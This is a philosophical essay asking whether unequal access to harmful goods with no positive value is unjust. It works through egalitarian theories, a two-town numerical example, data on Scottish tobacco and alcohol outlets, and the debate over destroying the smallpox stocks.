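# Is unequal access to harmful goods unjust when the goods have no positive value?

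## The question, its terms and a worked example

A harmful good is something that people can hold or use and that makes someone worse off. "Good" here means what it means in "goods and services" and implies no praise. Many harmful goods also cure, build or protect. Others, at least in theory, benefit nobody, but even these tend to be easier for some people to get than for others. People who cannot get one may object that it is unjust for others to have it when they do not. The question for distributive justice is whether that complaint has any force when the good is worth nothing to anyone.

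Laws, institutions and policies distribute benefits and burdens among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* defines the subject as arguments about which of these frameworks and outcomes are morally preferable. Most of the literature deals with income, wealth and opportunity, but a rule about who may own a weapon also has distributive effects, since it determines who holds the weapon and, less directly, who suffers from it.

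### The puzzle

Complaints about unequal shares normally assume that the thing being shared is worth having. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* describes distributive justice as concerning the distribution of valuable things such as income and wealth. Philosophers make the same assumption when they debate "equality of what?", the question of which goods a just society should equalise. Some answer welfare, others resources, and others capabilities (people's real freedom to achieve valuable ends). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) states that, on all of these answers, the shares must reflect what people have reason to value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001), most egalitarians would equalise only things that serve people's real interests.

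A thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrates the assumption. Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an island who bid for its resources with clamshells and trade until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. Only then does the division count as equal, so a survivor who prefers a neighbour's bundle has grounds for complaint. If the neighbour's bundle also contained an object that did nothing for its owner, nobody would have a new reason to prefer that bundle, and no new complaint would arise. But if the object could also injure people who lacked one, they might want one for protection, although everyone would be at least as well off if the object had never reached the island. It is much less clear that this envy would give them grounds for complaint.

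The view that nobody can have a complaint about missing out on something worthless overlooks burdens. The strictest egalitarian principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on distributive justice requires the same level of material goods for everyone and counts burdens among them, so harm is one of the things that people can have more or less of. The opposite response appeals to the presumption of equality, the principle that everyone should get an equal share of any distributable good unless whoever favours an unequal division can justify it impartially. This presumption does not clearly support the people without the device, because it was designed for goods that people want a share of, and an equal share of a harmful good could be one each or none at all.

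### Access and value

Access means being able to obtain and use a thing, whether or not one does. Legal permission is not enough, since a person who may buy a device but could never afford it lacks access to it. Similarly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of equality, an opportunity must be a possibility that people can really take advantage of. Nobody has access under universal denial, only some people have it under one-sided access, and everybody has it under universal access.

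A thing has no positive value if no way of distributing it makes anyone better off than if nobody had it. Let w(i, A) denote the well-being of person i under arrangement A, and let D denote universal denial, the arrangement in which nobody has the thing. The thing has no positive value if w(i, A) ≤ w(i, D) for every person and every arrangement. It is harmful if w(i, A) < w(i, D) for at least one person under at least one arrangement.

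The comparison is always with universal denial, where nobody has the good. A town that acquires a weapon because its neighbour has one may become safer, but the weapon still has no positive value if both towns would do at least as well with no weapons at all. Wanting a good does not give it positive value either, since people want plenty of things that do not benefit them. The definition is demanding because a good does not meet it if even one person would be better off under any one arrangement than under universal denial.

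### Five views of equality and justice

In *Equality and Priority*, Derek Parfit (1997) distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, meaning that it is bad regardless of how the inequality arose, what it leads to, or whether the people concerned have ever heard of one another. They compare how well off people are, so on Parfit's definition an unequal distribution of some object matters only if it leaves some people worse off than others. A well-known objection to this view, the levelling-down objection, is that there is nothing good about removing an inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

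Deontic egalitarians object to inequality when it results from wrongful treatment, but do not think it bad in itself. They see no injustice in an inequality that nobody produced and nobody could alter. Some versions of the view apply only among members of one community, or only to what people produce by co-operating, and then only among those who contributed. Deontic egalitarians typically appeal to comparative justice, which concerns how someone is treated relative to other people. It may require anyone who gives certain goods to some people to give them to all. A complaint that others have something we lack is comparative, but a complaint of injury need not be, because an injury can wrong its victim whether or not anyone else escaped it.

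These two labels do not cover every view. Jeremy Moss, in *Egalitarianism and the Value of Equality*, points out that Parfit's distinction contains two others, one between the origin of an inequality and its outcome, and one between valuing equality intrinsically and valuing it in some other way. A person might care about outcomes, for instance, but object to inequality only because of what it does to people. Parfit himself notes that inequality can produce conflict, damage the self-respect of those at the bottom, or put some people in the power of others.

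On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how they compare with other people. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. The same applies to losses, so sparing a badly off person an injury counts for more than sparing a well-off person an equal one. But a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a small benefit to someone worse off.

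On the sufficiency view, what matters is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same amount. Its defenders have to say where the threshold for having enough lies and why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither priority nor sufficiency is egalitarian in the strict sense, since neither calls for equal holdings, though current usage is looser.

Relational equality is the view that justice requires people to stand as equals, with none under another's arbitrary power. Its defenders think much of the debate about who gets what share misses the point of equality. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, for example, argued that power is poorly described as something people have shares of, because it is a relation between people that institutions create and sustain, and nobody owns it as they own land. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account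 of egalitarianism, many relational egalitarians object in particular to unchecked power, meaning power without accountability or democratic control. Someone who holds this view can object to a device its owner never uses, if merely owning it makes other people depend on the owner's goodwill.

### Who has access and who bears the harm

To call two people equal, we have to specify in what respect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality starts its analysis from this point. With a harmful good, people easily confuse equal access to the good with equal shares of the harm it causes.

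Access to a harmful good and the harm it causes can be distributed differently. Suppose that only one household in a valley has a useless furnace, and its fumes settle evenly over every house. Access is unequal, but everyone is harmed equally. The reverse is true if every household has a furnace but the fumes injure only people with weak lungs. So "the distribution is unjust" is ambiguous unless the speaker says which distribution they mean. The remedies differ too. A person who objects to unequal access wants a furnace or wants the neighbour to lose theirs, while a person who objects to the fumes wants clean air or compensation, and might well be worse off with a furnace of their own.

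Access is fully equal both when everybody has the thing and when nobody does. In *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered*, Gustaf Arrhenius and Mosquera describe as the received view that inequality between people reduces the egalitarian value of a population, while equality between them adds nothing. On the version they set out, that value falls as pairwise relations of inequality increase. The same idea can be applied to access by counting the pairs of people whose access is unequal. With two groups of n people each, there are n × n such pairs if only one group has the thing, and none if both groups have it or neither does.

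A demand for equal access therefore does not, by itself, favour universal access over universal denial. Parfit makes a parallel point about well-being. The principle that inequality is bad does not imply that it is worse for everyone to be equally badly off than equally well off. That conclusion needs a second principle, that it is better if people are better off. With vaccines or schools, hardly anyone notices that a second principle is needed, because it is obviously better for everyone to have them than for no one to. This is not obvious for a good with no positive value, so favouring either universal access or universal denial requires a separate argument.

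### North and South

For example, two towns, North and South, have equal populations. Someone invents a device that gives its holders no benefit and can injure other people. Either nobody gets the device (universal denial), only North gets it, or both towns do. Under universal denial, each person in North has a well-being level of 10 and each person in South has a level of 6. This difference has an earlier, unrelated cause.

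The results depend on how people behave once they have it, and there are two cases.

In Case 1, misuse dominates. When only North has the device, a few of its people misuse it, and South falls from 6 to 5. When both towns have it, more people misuse it and injuries rise in both, so North falls to 8 and South to 4.

In Case 2, deterrence matters. When only North has the device, South cannot deter North and falls to 3. When both towns have it, each has a reason not to use it. South then recovers most of its loss, rising to 5.5, while North falls to 9 because it now has something to fear.

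| Arrangement | North | South | North's loss against universal denial | South's loss against universal denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal denial (both cases) | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1, one-sided access (North only) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Case 1, universal access | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Case 2, one-sided access (North only) | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Case 2, universal access | 9 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two columns of figures show people's levels and the last two show the distribution of harm. No figure for North exceeds 10 and no figure for South exceeds 6, so in both cases nobody is better off than under universal denial. The device has no positive value even in Case 2, where South would gain 2.5 by getting what North already has. In Case 1 the same step would lower South's level by a further 1.

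Universal access gives both towns the device in both cases, but the harm is distributed differently. In Case 1 the towns lose the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 4. In Case 2 North loses twice as much as South, and the gap narrows to 3.5. Under one-sided access, only North has the device, and South bears all the harm in both cases.

The numbers are only illustrative. Parfit used figures in the same way and warned that they look more precise than comparisons of well-being can be, even in principle. As in his examples, each unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, so a fall from 6 to 5 is as large a loss as a fall from 10 to 9. The units represent how well people's lives go, which may include health, length of life and opportunities as well as happiness. They do not represent money or any other resource, because the same sum usually does more for a poor person than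 for a rich one.

To keep the example simple, the same people exist under every arrangement, and everyone in a town is at that town's level. Nobody deserves to be better off than anybody else, and neither town has a prior claim to the device. Real disputes are rarely this simple, but a complaint that fails under these conditions would need some further fact to support it.

Suppose, then, that someone in South says of North, "they have it and we do not." The sensible place to begin is with the value of the device, because if it does benefit somebody the dispute is an ordinary one about a share of something worth having. The remaining checks concern the refusal, the resulting inequality and the harm, and they apply equally to a dangerous AI model, whether its developer publishes it for anyone to download or reserves its riskier capabilities for vetted users. In order, they are:

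1. Is the good really worthless to everyone?
2. Does refusing someone access wrong that person?
3. Is the resulting inequality bad in itself?
4. How badly off are the people who bear the harm?
5. Does everyone have enough, and does anyone have too much?
6. Does access give some people power over others?

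## Checking whether the good is worthless to everyone

The definition of no positive value covers every person under every arrangement, and nobody can check every case for a real good. Three tests cover most of the important cases: whether a sole holder would gain from the good, whether anyone would gain if everybody held it, and whether holders would throw it away if nobody else had one.

### Three tests and four kinds of good

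The sole-holder test compares a world in which everyone is denied the good with one in which only one person or group has it. If anyone gains in the second world, the good has positive value, even if that person does not hold it. For instance, a shopkeeper who makes a living by selling a poisonous tonic is better off than if the tonic did not exist.

The universal-access test makes the same comparison when everyone has the good. It is needed because some goods, such as telephones, are useless to a single owner but useful when many people have them. Neither test covers cases where several people, but not everyone, have the good. A few allied holders might benefit together at everyone else's expense, so a good that benefits nobody in either test should still be checked for this possibility.

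The discard test concerns why people keep a good. A household that keeps a gun only because its neighbours have guns would lose nothing by handing it in once the neighbours had none. The test provides weaker evidence than the other two, since people also keep things that do them no good. A smoker, for example, may be unable to give up cigarettes but still be better off without them.

Together the tests separate four kinds of harmful good, including goods that harm the holder, like the tonic, and goods that harm only other people, like the device in Case 1.

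Positional goods, whose worth to the holder depends on how many others have them, may or may not have positive value. Suppose a new device lets North steal from South. If only North has it, North rises from 10 to 12 and South falls from 6 to 3. If both towns have it, the thefts cancel out, and the cost of the devices leaves North at 9 and South at 5. Nobody gains under universal access, but the device still has positive value because North gains when it alone has one. The device in Case 2 is also positional, since South has a use for it only once North has it, but it has no positive value.

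Dual-use goods can cause harm, but they can also protect people or help produce things. An explosive that can kill people can also clear rock for a road, and the road is still worth having if every country owns the explosive.

| Kind of good | Does a sole holder gain? | Does anyone gain if all hold it? | Would holders discard it if nobody else had it? | Does it have no positive value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
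| Harmful to the holder | No | No | Yes, unless habit or ignorance stops them | Yes, if nobody profits from supplying it |
| Harmful only to others | No | No | They would lose nothing by it | Yes |
| Positional, gives an advantage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Positional, useful only as a defence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual-use | Usually | Yes | No | No |

People who call a good worthless often consider only what would happen if everyone had it. Nobody would be better off if everyone had a stealing device, but that doesn't help South while North has the only one.

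### Worthless compared with what?

The value of a thing to someone depends on the baseline situation, B, that we compare it with. The value to person i of moving from B to arrangement A is w(i, A) − w(i, B).

In Case 2, universal access leaves South 0.5 worse off than universal denial would, but 2.5 better off than one-sided access would. A northerner who says that the device is worth nothing to South and a southerner who says that South needs it may therefore both be right, because they may be comparing the same outcome, with the same device, to different alternatives. In many disputes about whether a thing "has no value", including some about nuclear weapons, the two sides could likewise agree on all the facts.

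Which baseline matters depends on what people can still decide. If North can be persuaded to give up its device, South does better to ask for that than for a device of its own, because its level would then be 6 rather than 5.5. If North refuses, South's level will be 3 without a device and 5.5 with one. South then has a good reason to want a device, even though it has no positive value and would be useless if no one else had one. But South cannot say that it has missed out on a benefit, since its own device would only restore part of what it lost because of North's.

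Economists have measured a gap of this kind for social media. The usual estimate of a product's value to its users assumes that everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, point out that this leaves out any harm the product does to people who do not use it. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of being the only one of your friends not on TikTok, and feeling more left out as each friend joins. The researchers ran experiments about TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had real incentives to answer truthfully. By the usual measure, both platforms made the students better off. Once the researchers counted the effects on non-users, both made the students worse off, and some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

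This is close to the discard test, since students keep an app largely because other students have it. But it does not show that the apps have no positive value. According to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article about a 2024 draft of the study, 57% of the students preferred a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram. For each app, more than four in ten did not. If even one of them really is better off with the app than in a world without it, the app does not meet the definition, however bad its average effect is.

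### When the people with more access are worse off

People who complain that "they have it and we do not" assume that having the good is better than lacking it. If the good harms the people who use it, those with grounds to object may instead be the people with too much access to it.

Shops that sell tobacco and alcohol are an example. Shortt, Tisch and colleagues (2015), in *A cross-sectional analysis of the relationship between tobacco and alcohol outlet density*, mapped them across Scotland. They found 10,161 tobacco outlets for 2012 in the register that all Scottish tobacco retailers must join by law, and they got the addresses of premises with alcohol licences from local licensing boards. For each of 6,502 small areas, they estimated the density of outlets within 800 metres of the population centre, a plausible walking distance, giving more weight to nearer outlets. They then sorted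 the areas into fifths by the share of residents receiving means-tested benefits.

| Neighbourhoods, by income deprivation | Tobacco outlets | Alcohol to take away | Alcohol to drink on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least deprived fifth | 49.6 | 25.0 | 59.7 |
| Second fifth | 64.3 | 30.4 | 76.4 |
| Middle fifth | 86.1 | 40.2 | 89.6 |
| Fourth fifth | 94.6 | 46.6 | 82.0 |
| Most deprived fifth | 99.9 | 52.9 | 69.6 |

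The figures are densities per 10,000 people. The weighting makes them higher than a plain count of shops would be, so the comparison between rows matters more than any single number. Tobacco outlets and alcohol shops were about twice as dense in the most deprived fifth as in the least deprived. Pubs and restaurants were densest in areas of middling deprivation. The researchers also classed 59% of the most deprived neighbourhoods as having high availability of both tobacco and alcohol, against 16% of the least deprived.

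Harm follows a similar gradient. According to figures cited by Shortt and colleagues, smoking accounts for 32% of deaths in the most deprived parts of Scotland and 15% in more affluent areas. That does not prove that the shops cause the deaths, since shops may open where people already smoke and drink. In *Is local alcohol outlet density related to alcohol-related morbidity and mortality*, Richardson, Hill and colleagues (2015) found more alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scottish neighbourhoods with more outlets, and the link was stronger for shops than for pubs. The link held even for people too young to buy alcohol legally, though not for those aged 18 to 25. This is still a correlation, but we would expect to see it if easier access did some of the damage.

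But Shortt and colleagues also found that the density of outlets falls again in the very poorest areas, where at least 40% of residents receive means-tested benefits. There are only 105 such areas, and the researchers suggest that they may be too poor to support shops of any kind. Yet they cite evidence that harm from tobacco and alcohol is highest there, perhaps because people buy contraband. Counting shops is therefore an imperfect way to measure access.

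People disagree about whether tobacco and alcohol have any positive value. Many people enjoy drinking, and pubs give them somewhere to meet friends. Retailers earn money from both products. On a libertarian view, adults are the best judges of what is good for them, so their buying cigarettes is evidence that cigarettes benefit them. Shortt and colleagues object that such arguments leave out the conditions that shape people's habits, including the number of shops nearby. This objection is fair for smoking, because addiction makes choice a poor guide to benefit. It is less convincing for alcohol, which has positive value under the strict definition if even one person drinks moderately and is happy doing so.

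The reversed complaint does not depend on whether the good is worthless to everyone. The residents of a poor neighbourhood only need to show that the extra tobacconists leave them worse off on balance. They want less access, and opening more tobacconists in affluent districts would equalise access without helping them.

### Burdens that somebody has to take

Political philosophers are familiar with complaints about having too much of a bad thing. In *Hard work*, Michael Walzer discusses what he calls negative goods, meaning harsh or degrading jobs that nobody would take if they had even minimally attractive alternatives, and that tend to bring poverty, ill health and danger. Society still needs someone to do them. *Spheres of Justice #8* (2019), a blog summary of Walzer's argument, gives mining and some soldiering as examples. It notes that such work has often fallen to slaves, resident aliens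 and guest workers, and that Rousseau thought citizens should share it.

Walzer's negative goods are bad for the people who have them, but they do not meet the definition of no positive value because they can benefit others. A coal miner's job, for example, may ruin the miner's lungs while supplying the fuel that heats a city. The sole-holder test therefore has to consider effects on people who do not hold the good.

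Economists have a more formal theory of how to share burdens. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) uses "manna" for whatever a group has to divide, and defines bads as "non disposable items generating disutility", such as household chores, teaching loads and noxious facilities that cities have to place somewhere. The paper studies a method called competitive division, which for chores works as if each chore carried a wage and everyone had to earn the same total. Each person then picks the least unpleasant set of chores that earns that total.

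In one of the economists' examples, two people must do three chores, a, b and c, and can split any of them. Chore a lowers the first person's well-being by 1 unit and the second person's by 2. Chore b lowers the first person's by 3 and the second person's by 1. Chore c lowers each person's by 1. One competitive division gives the first person chore a and half of c, and the second person chore b and the other half of c, so each loses 1.5. In another, the first person does only a and loses 1, while the second does b and c and loses 2. There are four such outcomes, and in none of them would either person prefer the other's share. When people instead divide goods by the same method, and have the kind of preferences the economists assume, each person can end up with only one level of well-being.

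We can't avoid the difficulty by treating exemption from a chore as a good and dividing exemptions instead. Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain that with three people and one chore, there are two exemptions to hand out, but no one can use more than one, and dividing ordinary goods involves no such limit. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020) also contains a counterexample to the idea that bads can be turned into goods, and a proof that the problem with only bads is PPAD-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no fast general way to solve it.

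When a group has less of some bad to divide, someone can even end up worse off than before. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no rule can always prevent this if it picks a single outcome every time and ensures that everyone does at least as well as with an equal portion of every item.

All these results assume that the group cannot throw the bads away. If the two people in the example could leave the chores undone without losing anything else, both would lose 0, which is better for both than any of the four competitive outcomes, and there would be nothing left to divide. The same is true of a harmful good with no positive value that people can destroy without losing anything. Nobody needs to have it, so a division being equal is no reason to carry it out.

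Real disposal is often harder. Getting rid of something toxic may mean that somebody else has to live next to it, and then the group is dividing a bad again. The theory also fits weapons poorly, because it treats each person's well-being as depending only on their own share, whereas a weapon mostly hurts people other than its owner. The owner loses nothing by keeping it and so has no reason to throw it away. Others would have to persuade or compel the owner to do so, and would need a way to check that the weapon was gone.

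### The smallpox stocks

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, seems to have no positive value. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century alone (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*), and it remains the only human disease eradicated globally. Governments then reduced access to the virus, and the number of laboratories holding it fell from 75 in 1975 to two by 1984, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. The two that hold it today are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. Under the rules described in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome.

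In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), recommended destroying the remaining variola virus. This was due to happen in 1999, according to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*. The Assembly has repeatedly postponed it. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus for research, with a review in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

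Lane (2011), in *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, argues for destroying the smallpox virus stocks held by the United States and Russia. By then, most of the research that WHO had approved was complete. Lane writes that hostile states or terrorists can point to these stocks to justify arsenals of their own, and that if the known stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate. A discovery in 2014 weakens the last argument. Workers at a US facility found 16 old vials, six of which contained viable smallpox virus that nobody had known about. Even if the known stocks were destroyed, forgotten vials like these could cause an outbreak by accident.

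On the other side, Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argues that the virus can alter the human immune response in ways scientists are only beginning to understand, and that studying these effects may require intact virus. He adds that laboratories can now recreate smallpox or something like it. Lane agrees, but thinks this makes the fate of the official stocks less important. Both have a point, because the ability to recreate the virus makes defences more valuable and a destroyed stock easier to replace.

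If no variola existed anywhere and nobody could make it, a smallpox drug would have no patients, and most of the research on the stocks would have no purpose. But destroying the vials in Atlanta and Novosibirsk would not achieve this, since the genome is public and there may be more forgotten samples. Given the world as it is, better drugs and diagnostic tests are worth having. Much of the case for keeping the virus is therefore defensive, like South's reason for wanting the device in Case 2.

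Part of the case does not depend on the threat of smallpox. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) lists among the benefits of smallpox research a vaccine and a drug, tecovirimat, that doctors later used against mpox, a related disease. It is unclear how much the live virus contributed to either. The vaccine is made from a different virus, and the main studies behind tecovirimat's approval used monkeypox in primates and rabbitpox in rabbits, with variola studies as supporting evidence. Still, if work on the stocks left even one mpox patient better off, variola has positive value in the strict sense. On the evidence so far, it is best classed as dual-use.

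At a meeting in 2018, WHO's advisory committee considered each use of the live virus separately. Most members thought that developing safer vaccines required no live virus beyond the studies already approved. They were divided about diagnostic tests, and most thought that developing new antiviral drugs did require it. According to the National Academies, by 2023 the committee regarded live virus as essential for all three. A classification can therefore go out of date as the research changes, and people can still reject it. The People's Health Movement, a civil-society network, has repeatedly called for the stocks to be destroyed.

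The usual error in this first check is to call a whole technology worthless when only some of its uses are. A deliberate release of smallpox could ruin everyone it touched, including the people who planned it, but a vial of the virus used in a drug trial still has value. The opposite error is to defend every use of a technology because one of them saves lives. It is better to classify uses one at a time, as far as it is possible to grant or refuse them separately. Refusing a laboratory variola, the smallpox virus, does not stop it from studying vaccinia, the virus in the vaccine. But testing a drug against variola itself requires the same live virus that could start an epidemic. AI models that find flaws in software raise a similar difficulty, since attackers and defenders can use the same ability. When nobody can separate the harmful use from the helpful one, people who are refused access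 have a real complaint, because they lose the helpful use as well.

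## Checking whether being refused access wrongs anyone

Suppose a city issues permits to keep a poison that can kill people and benefits nobody, not even as a pesticide or a source of income. A resident who is refused a permit has lost nothing that would have improved their life, but they may still feel wronged. They might complain that the city has kept an advantage from them, closed off an option, or treated them worse than their neighbours. Only the complaint about treatment has much chance of success, because it does not depend on the poison being worth having.

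### Whether access is an advantage

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen posed the question "equality of what?" One answer is satisfaction, but people who live with injustice often come to want less. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, cites Sen's work on women whose preferences have adjusted to their second-class status. Their lives would seem mostly fine if judged by satisfaction, so philosophers have looked for something else that a just society should distribute.

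The political philosopher John Rawls defined primary goods as things that people have reason to want whatever their other aims. They include basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the public conditions that help people see their lives as worthwhile. A useless poison is not a primary good, because it doesn't help people achieve any aim. If holders could sell their permits, the permits would count as wealth, but then the sellers would gain and the poison would fail the sole-holder test.

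A permit is also a legal liberty, but Rawls did not think that justice protects every liberty. His first principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that each person has an equal claim to a "fully adequate scheme" of basic rights and liberties. The freedom to keep poison is hardly basic. Under an earlier version of the principle, each person would have the most extensive basic liberty that everyone could have together. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who devised the island auction) objected that most people want less liberty than that. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on choice Notes for November 14*, his examples included the liberty to use drugs and to pollute, which many people would rather restrict.

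Ronald Dworkin argued for equality of resources. His auction leaves more room than Rawls's list for a complaint about a harmful good, because it values goods by what people want. An islander who craved a neighbour's poison would have grounds for complaint, even though the poison would do the islander no good. But Dworkin treated cravings that people wish they did not have as something like a handicap, so an islander with such a craving would have a case for help in overcoming it rather than for poison. Other islanders might bid for the poison just to keep it from everyone else. The price would then reflect how much they feared it, and would be no evidence that owning it was an advantage.

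Sen thought equal resources were the wrong goal because people need different amounts to reach the same level. A wheelchair user needs more to get around than someone who can walk, and a pregnant woman needs more food than one who is not pregnant. He and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed looking at capabilities instead. If capabilities include everything people are actually able to do and be, they include the ability to poison a neighbour.

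Nussbaum argues that a theory of justice cannot simply promote freedom. Some freedoms limit others, as when firms' freedom to pollute reduces other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. She regards some freedoms as central to justice, some as trivial, and some as positively bad. Riding a motorcycle without a helmet is one of her examples of a trivial freedom. Her examples of bad ones include an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, which she thinks is unjust by definition.

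Sen replied in a public discussion in 2001 that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which is good in itself even though some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum finds this absurd for freedoms such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty. A society that allows this has already committed an injustice, whatever any particular husband does. I think her argument is stronger, because Sen's comparison only works for abilities that also have decent uses.

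The freedom to keep a useless poison need not be unjust by definition, but it is not one of the ten capabilities that Nussbaum thinks every just society must guarantee up to some threshold. It also endangers several of those capabilities, including life, bodily health and security against assault. She also warns against judging a restriction by how much people mind it. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without helmets, and some citizens would pay very little for the right to vote, but justice entitles them only to the vote. Similarly, an applicant may desperately want a permit without being entitled to one.

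G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher who thought both welfare and resources mattered, argued for equal access to advantage, by which he meant anything that makes a person's life go better. He spoke of access because he did not want to compensate people for disadvantages they had chosen. His principle gives no reason to equalise access to something that is not an advantage. It does support the complaint of a resident poisoned by a permit holder, since poor health is a disadvantage and the resident did not choose it. But that complaint is about the harm, and giving the resident a permit would not address the harm.

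A refused applicant therefore doesn't miss out on a share of anything that justice distributes under any of these views, except possibly one whose craving Ronald Dworkin would count as a genuine preference. However, Nussbaum's list of capabilities and Rawls's primary goods both include the social bases of self-respect. The way the city refuses the poison might threaten an applicant's self-respect, even though lacking the poison does not.

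### Whether a bad option is worth having

If Sen is right that freedom is good whatever people do with it, the city takes something from applicants merely by closing off an option. The political philosopher Ian Carter has defended such a view. As Garnett explains, Carter distinguishes between the specific and non-specific value of a liberty. Its specific value is its value as a liberty to do some particular thing, such as practise a religion, and its non-specific value is its value simply as liberty. Carter measures a person's freedom roughly by how many combinations of actions other people leave open to them. A permit adds a few combinations, such as keeping the poison and going to work, or keeping it and staying at home. A refused applicant therefore has slightly less freedom, and on Carter's view has lost something of value.

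Hillel Steiner similarly holds that negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, is valuable in itself, and that its equal distribution is too. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz rejects both claims, and his *On the value of distributional equality* (2009) examines arguments against the second. Raz thinks freedom matters because it lets people lead autonomous lives, which requires worthwhile options. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend his life there with enough to eat. The man can decide when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but giving him more choices of this sort, or a bottle of poison, would not make him autonomous.

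Pellegrino also rejects Carter's view but explains why freedom seems so important. Some actions are valuable only when people perform them freely. A forced apology, for instance, is worth much less than a free one. Freedom is therefore necessary for that value but adds none of its own. On this account, when an option leads to nothing valuable, the freedom to choose it makes no value possible.

There are three main arguments for keeping bad options open. The first is that people are poor at predicting which options will turn out to be useful, so it makes sense to value having many. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* defends a version of this argument. The argument gives us good reason to doubt anyone who declares a technology worthless, particularly when the evidence may change, as it has with research on the smallpox virus. But it cannot support a complaint about being refused the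 poison once everyone accepts that the poison is worthless.

The second argument assumes that things make our lives go well only if we endorse them. Serena Olsaretti has argued that people are more likely to endorse a good life if they are free to reject it. For example, someone who stays sober in a town full of bars may be more committed to sobriety than someone in a town where nobody sells alcohol. The argument is plausible for temptations that mainly harm the person tempted, but less so for poison, since most people can value not killing their neighbours without having the means to kill them.

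The third argument comes from Wall's *Autonomy and Options*. Wall disagrees with Raz and holds that some people may need access to bad options to have an adequate range of options. By bad options he means ones that are immoral in some respects, and many such options also have good in them. A career in a cut-throat trade, for example, might be the only one that suits a particular person's talents, whereas the poison has no comparable benefit.

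The complaint about lost options also faces a problem with how we define "worthless". If an extra option makes its holder's life go slightly better, then a sole permit holder who never opens the bottle is better off than if everyone were refused, so the poison has positive value. By that standard, hardly anything people can own would have no positive value. If freedom instead matters without making anyone's life go better, the poison can be worthless, and refusing a permit may still take away some of the applicant's freedom. But the applicant then has to explain why we should care about a loss that leaves them no worse off.

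Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that freedom of choice has no value of its own, using five conditions that he thinks would have to hold if it did:

1. If rational people could prefer either of two options, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one of them.
2. Adding an option that every rational person must rank below one already available does not improve freedom of choice.
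3. Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse.
4. When there is only one option there is no choice, so no one-option situation offers better freedom of choice than another.
5. If one set of options is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but they conflict. Let B be buying insurance, S be going without it, and F be getting the same insurance for free. Rational people can disagree about B and S, so {B, S} offers better freedom of choice than {B}. Adding F cannot reduce freedom of choice, so {F, B, S} is at least as good as {B, S}. But every rational person prefers F to B and S, so adding them to {F} does not improve it, and {F} is at least as good as {F, B, S}. It follows that {F} offers better freedom of choice than {B}. Yet neither offers any choice, so by the fourth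 condition neither can be better.

Someone who shares Carter's view could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the second condition and insisting that even clearly inferior options add value. In Sen's example, they would have to say that a buyer who can already have a certain car gains something from also being offered a similar one with a defective gearbox, and it is hard to see what. A poison that endangers its owner and does nothing else resembles the defective car. A poison that endangers only other people is a less clear case, since a spiteful person might want it and not everyone thinks spite is irrational. But an option's appeal to a spiteful person is a strange reason for a city to provide it.

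Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is more choice better than less?* that an extra option can harm people even if they don't take it. One of his cases, which Pomona College's course notes discuss, concerns prenatal testing. Once parents can find out that a fetus has Down's syndrome and legally end the pregnancy, other people may hold them responsible for having a child with the condition, which used to be a matter of luck. Parents who would never have ended the pregnancy can therefore be worse off for having the option. Being refused a permit could spare an applicant similar troubles, since the police may question permit holders whenever someone nearby is poisoned, and a violent relative may demand the bottle.

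Even Carter and Steiner need not conclude that the city should issue permits. Dead people have no freedom, so a single poisoning could remove far more options than the permits create. Nussbaum also points out that one person is free to do something only if others are constrained from interfering. To protect the holders' freedom to keep the poison, the city would have to stop worried neighbours from confiscating it.

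### Fairness when nobody has a claim

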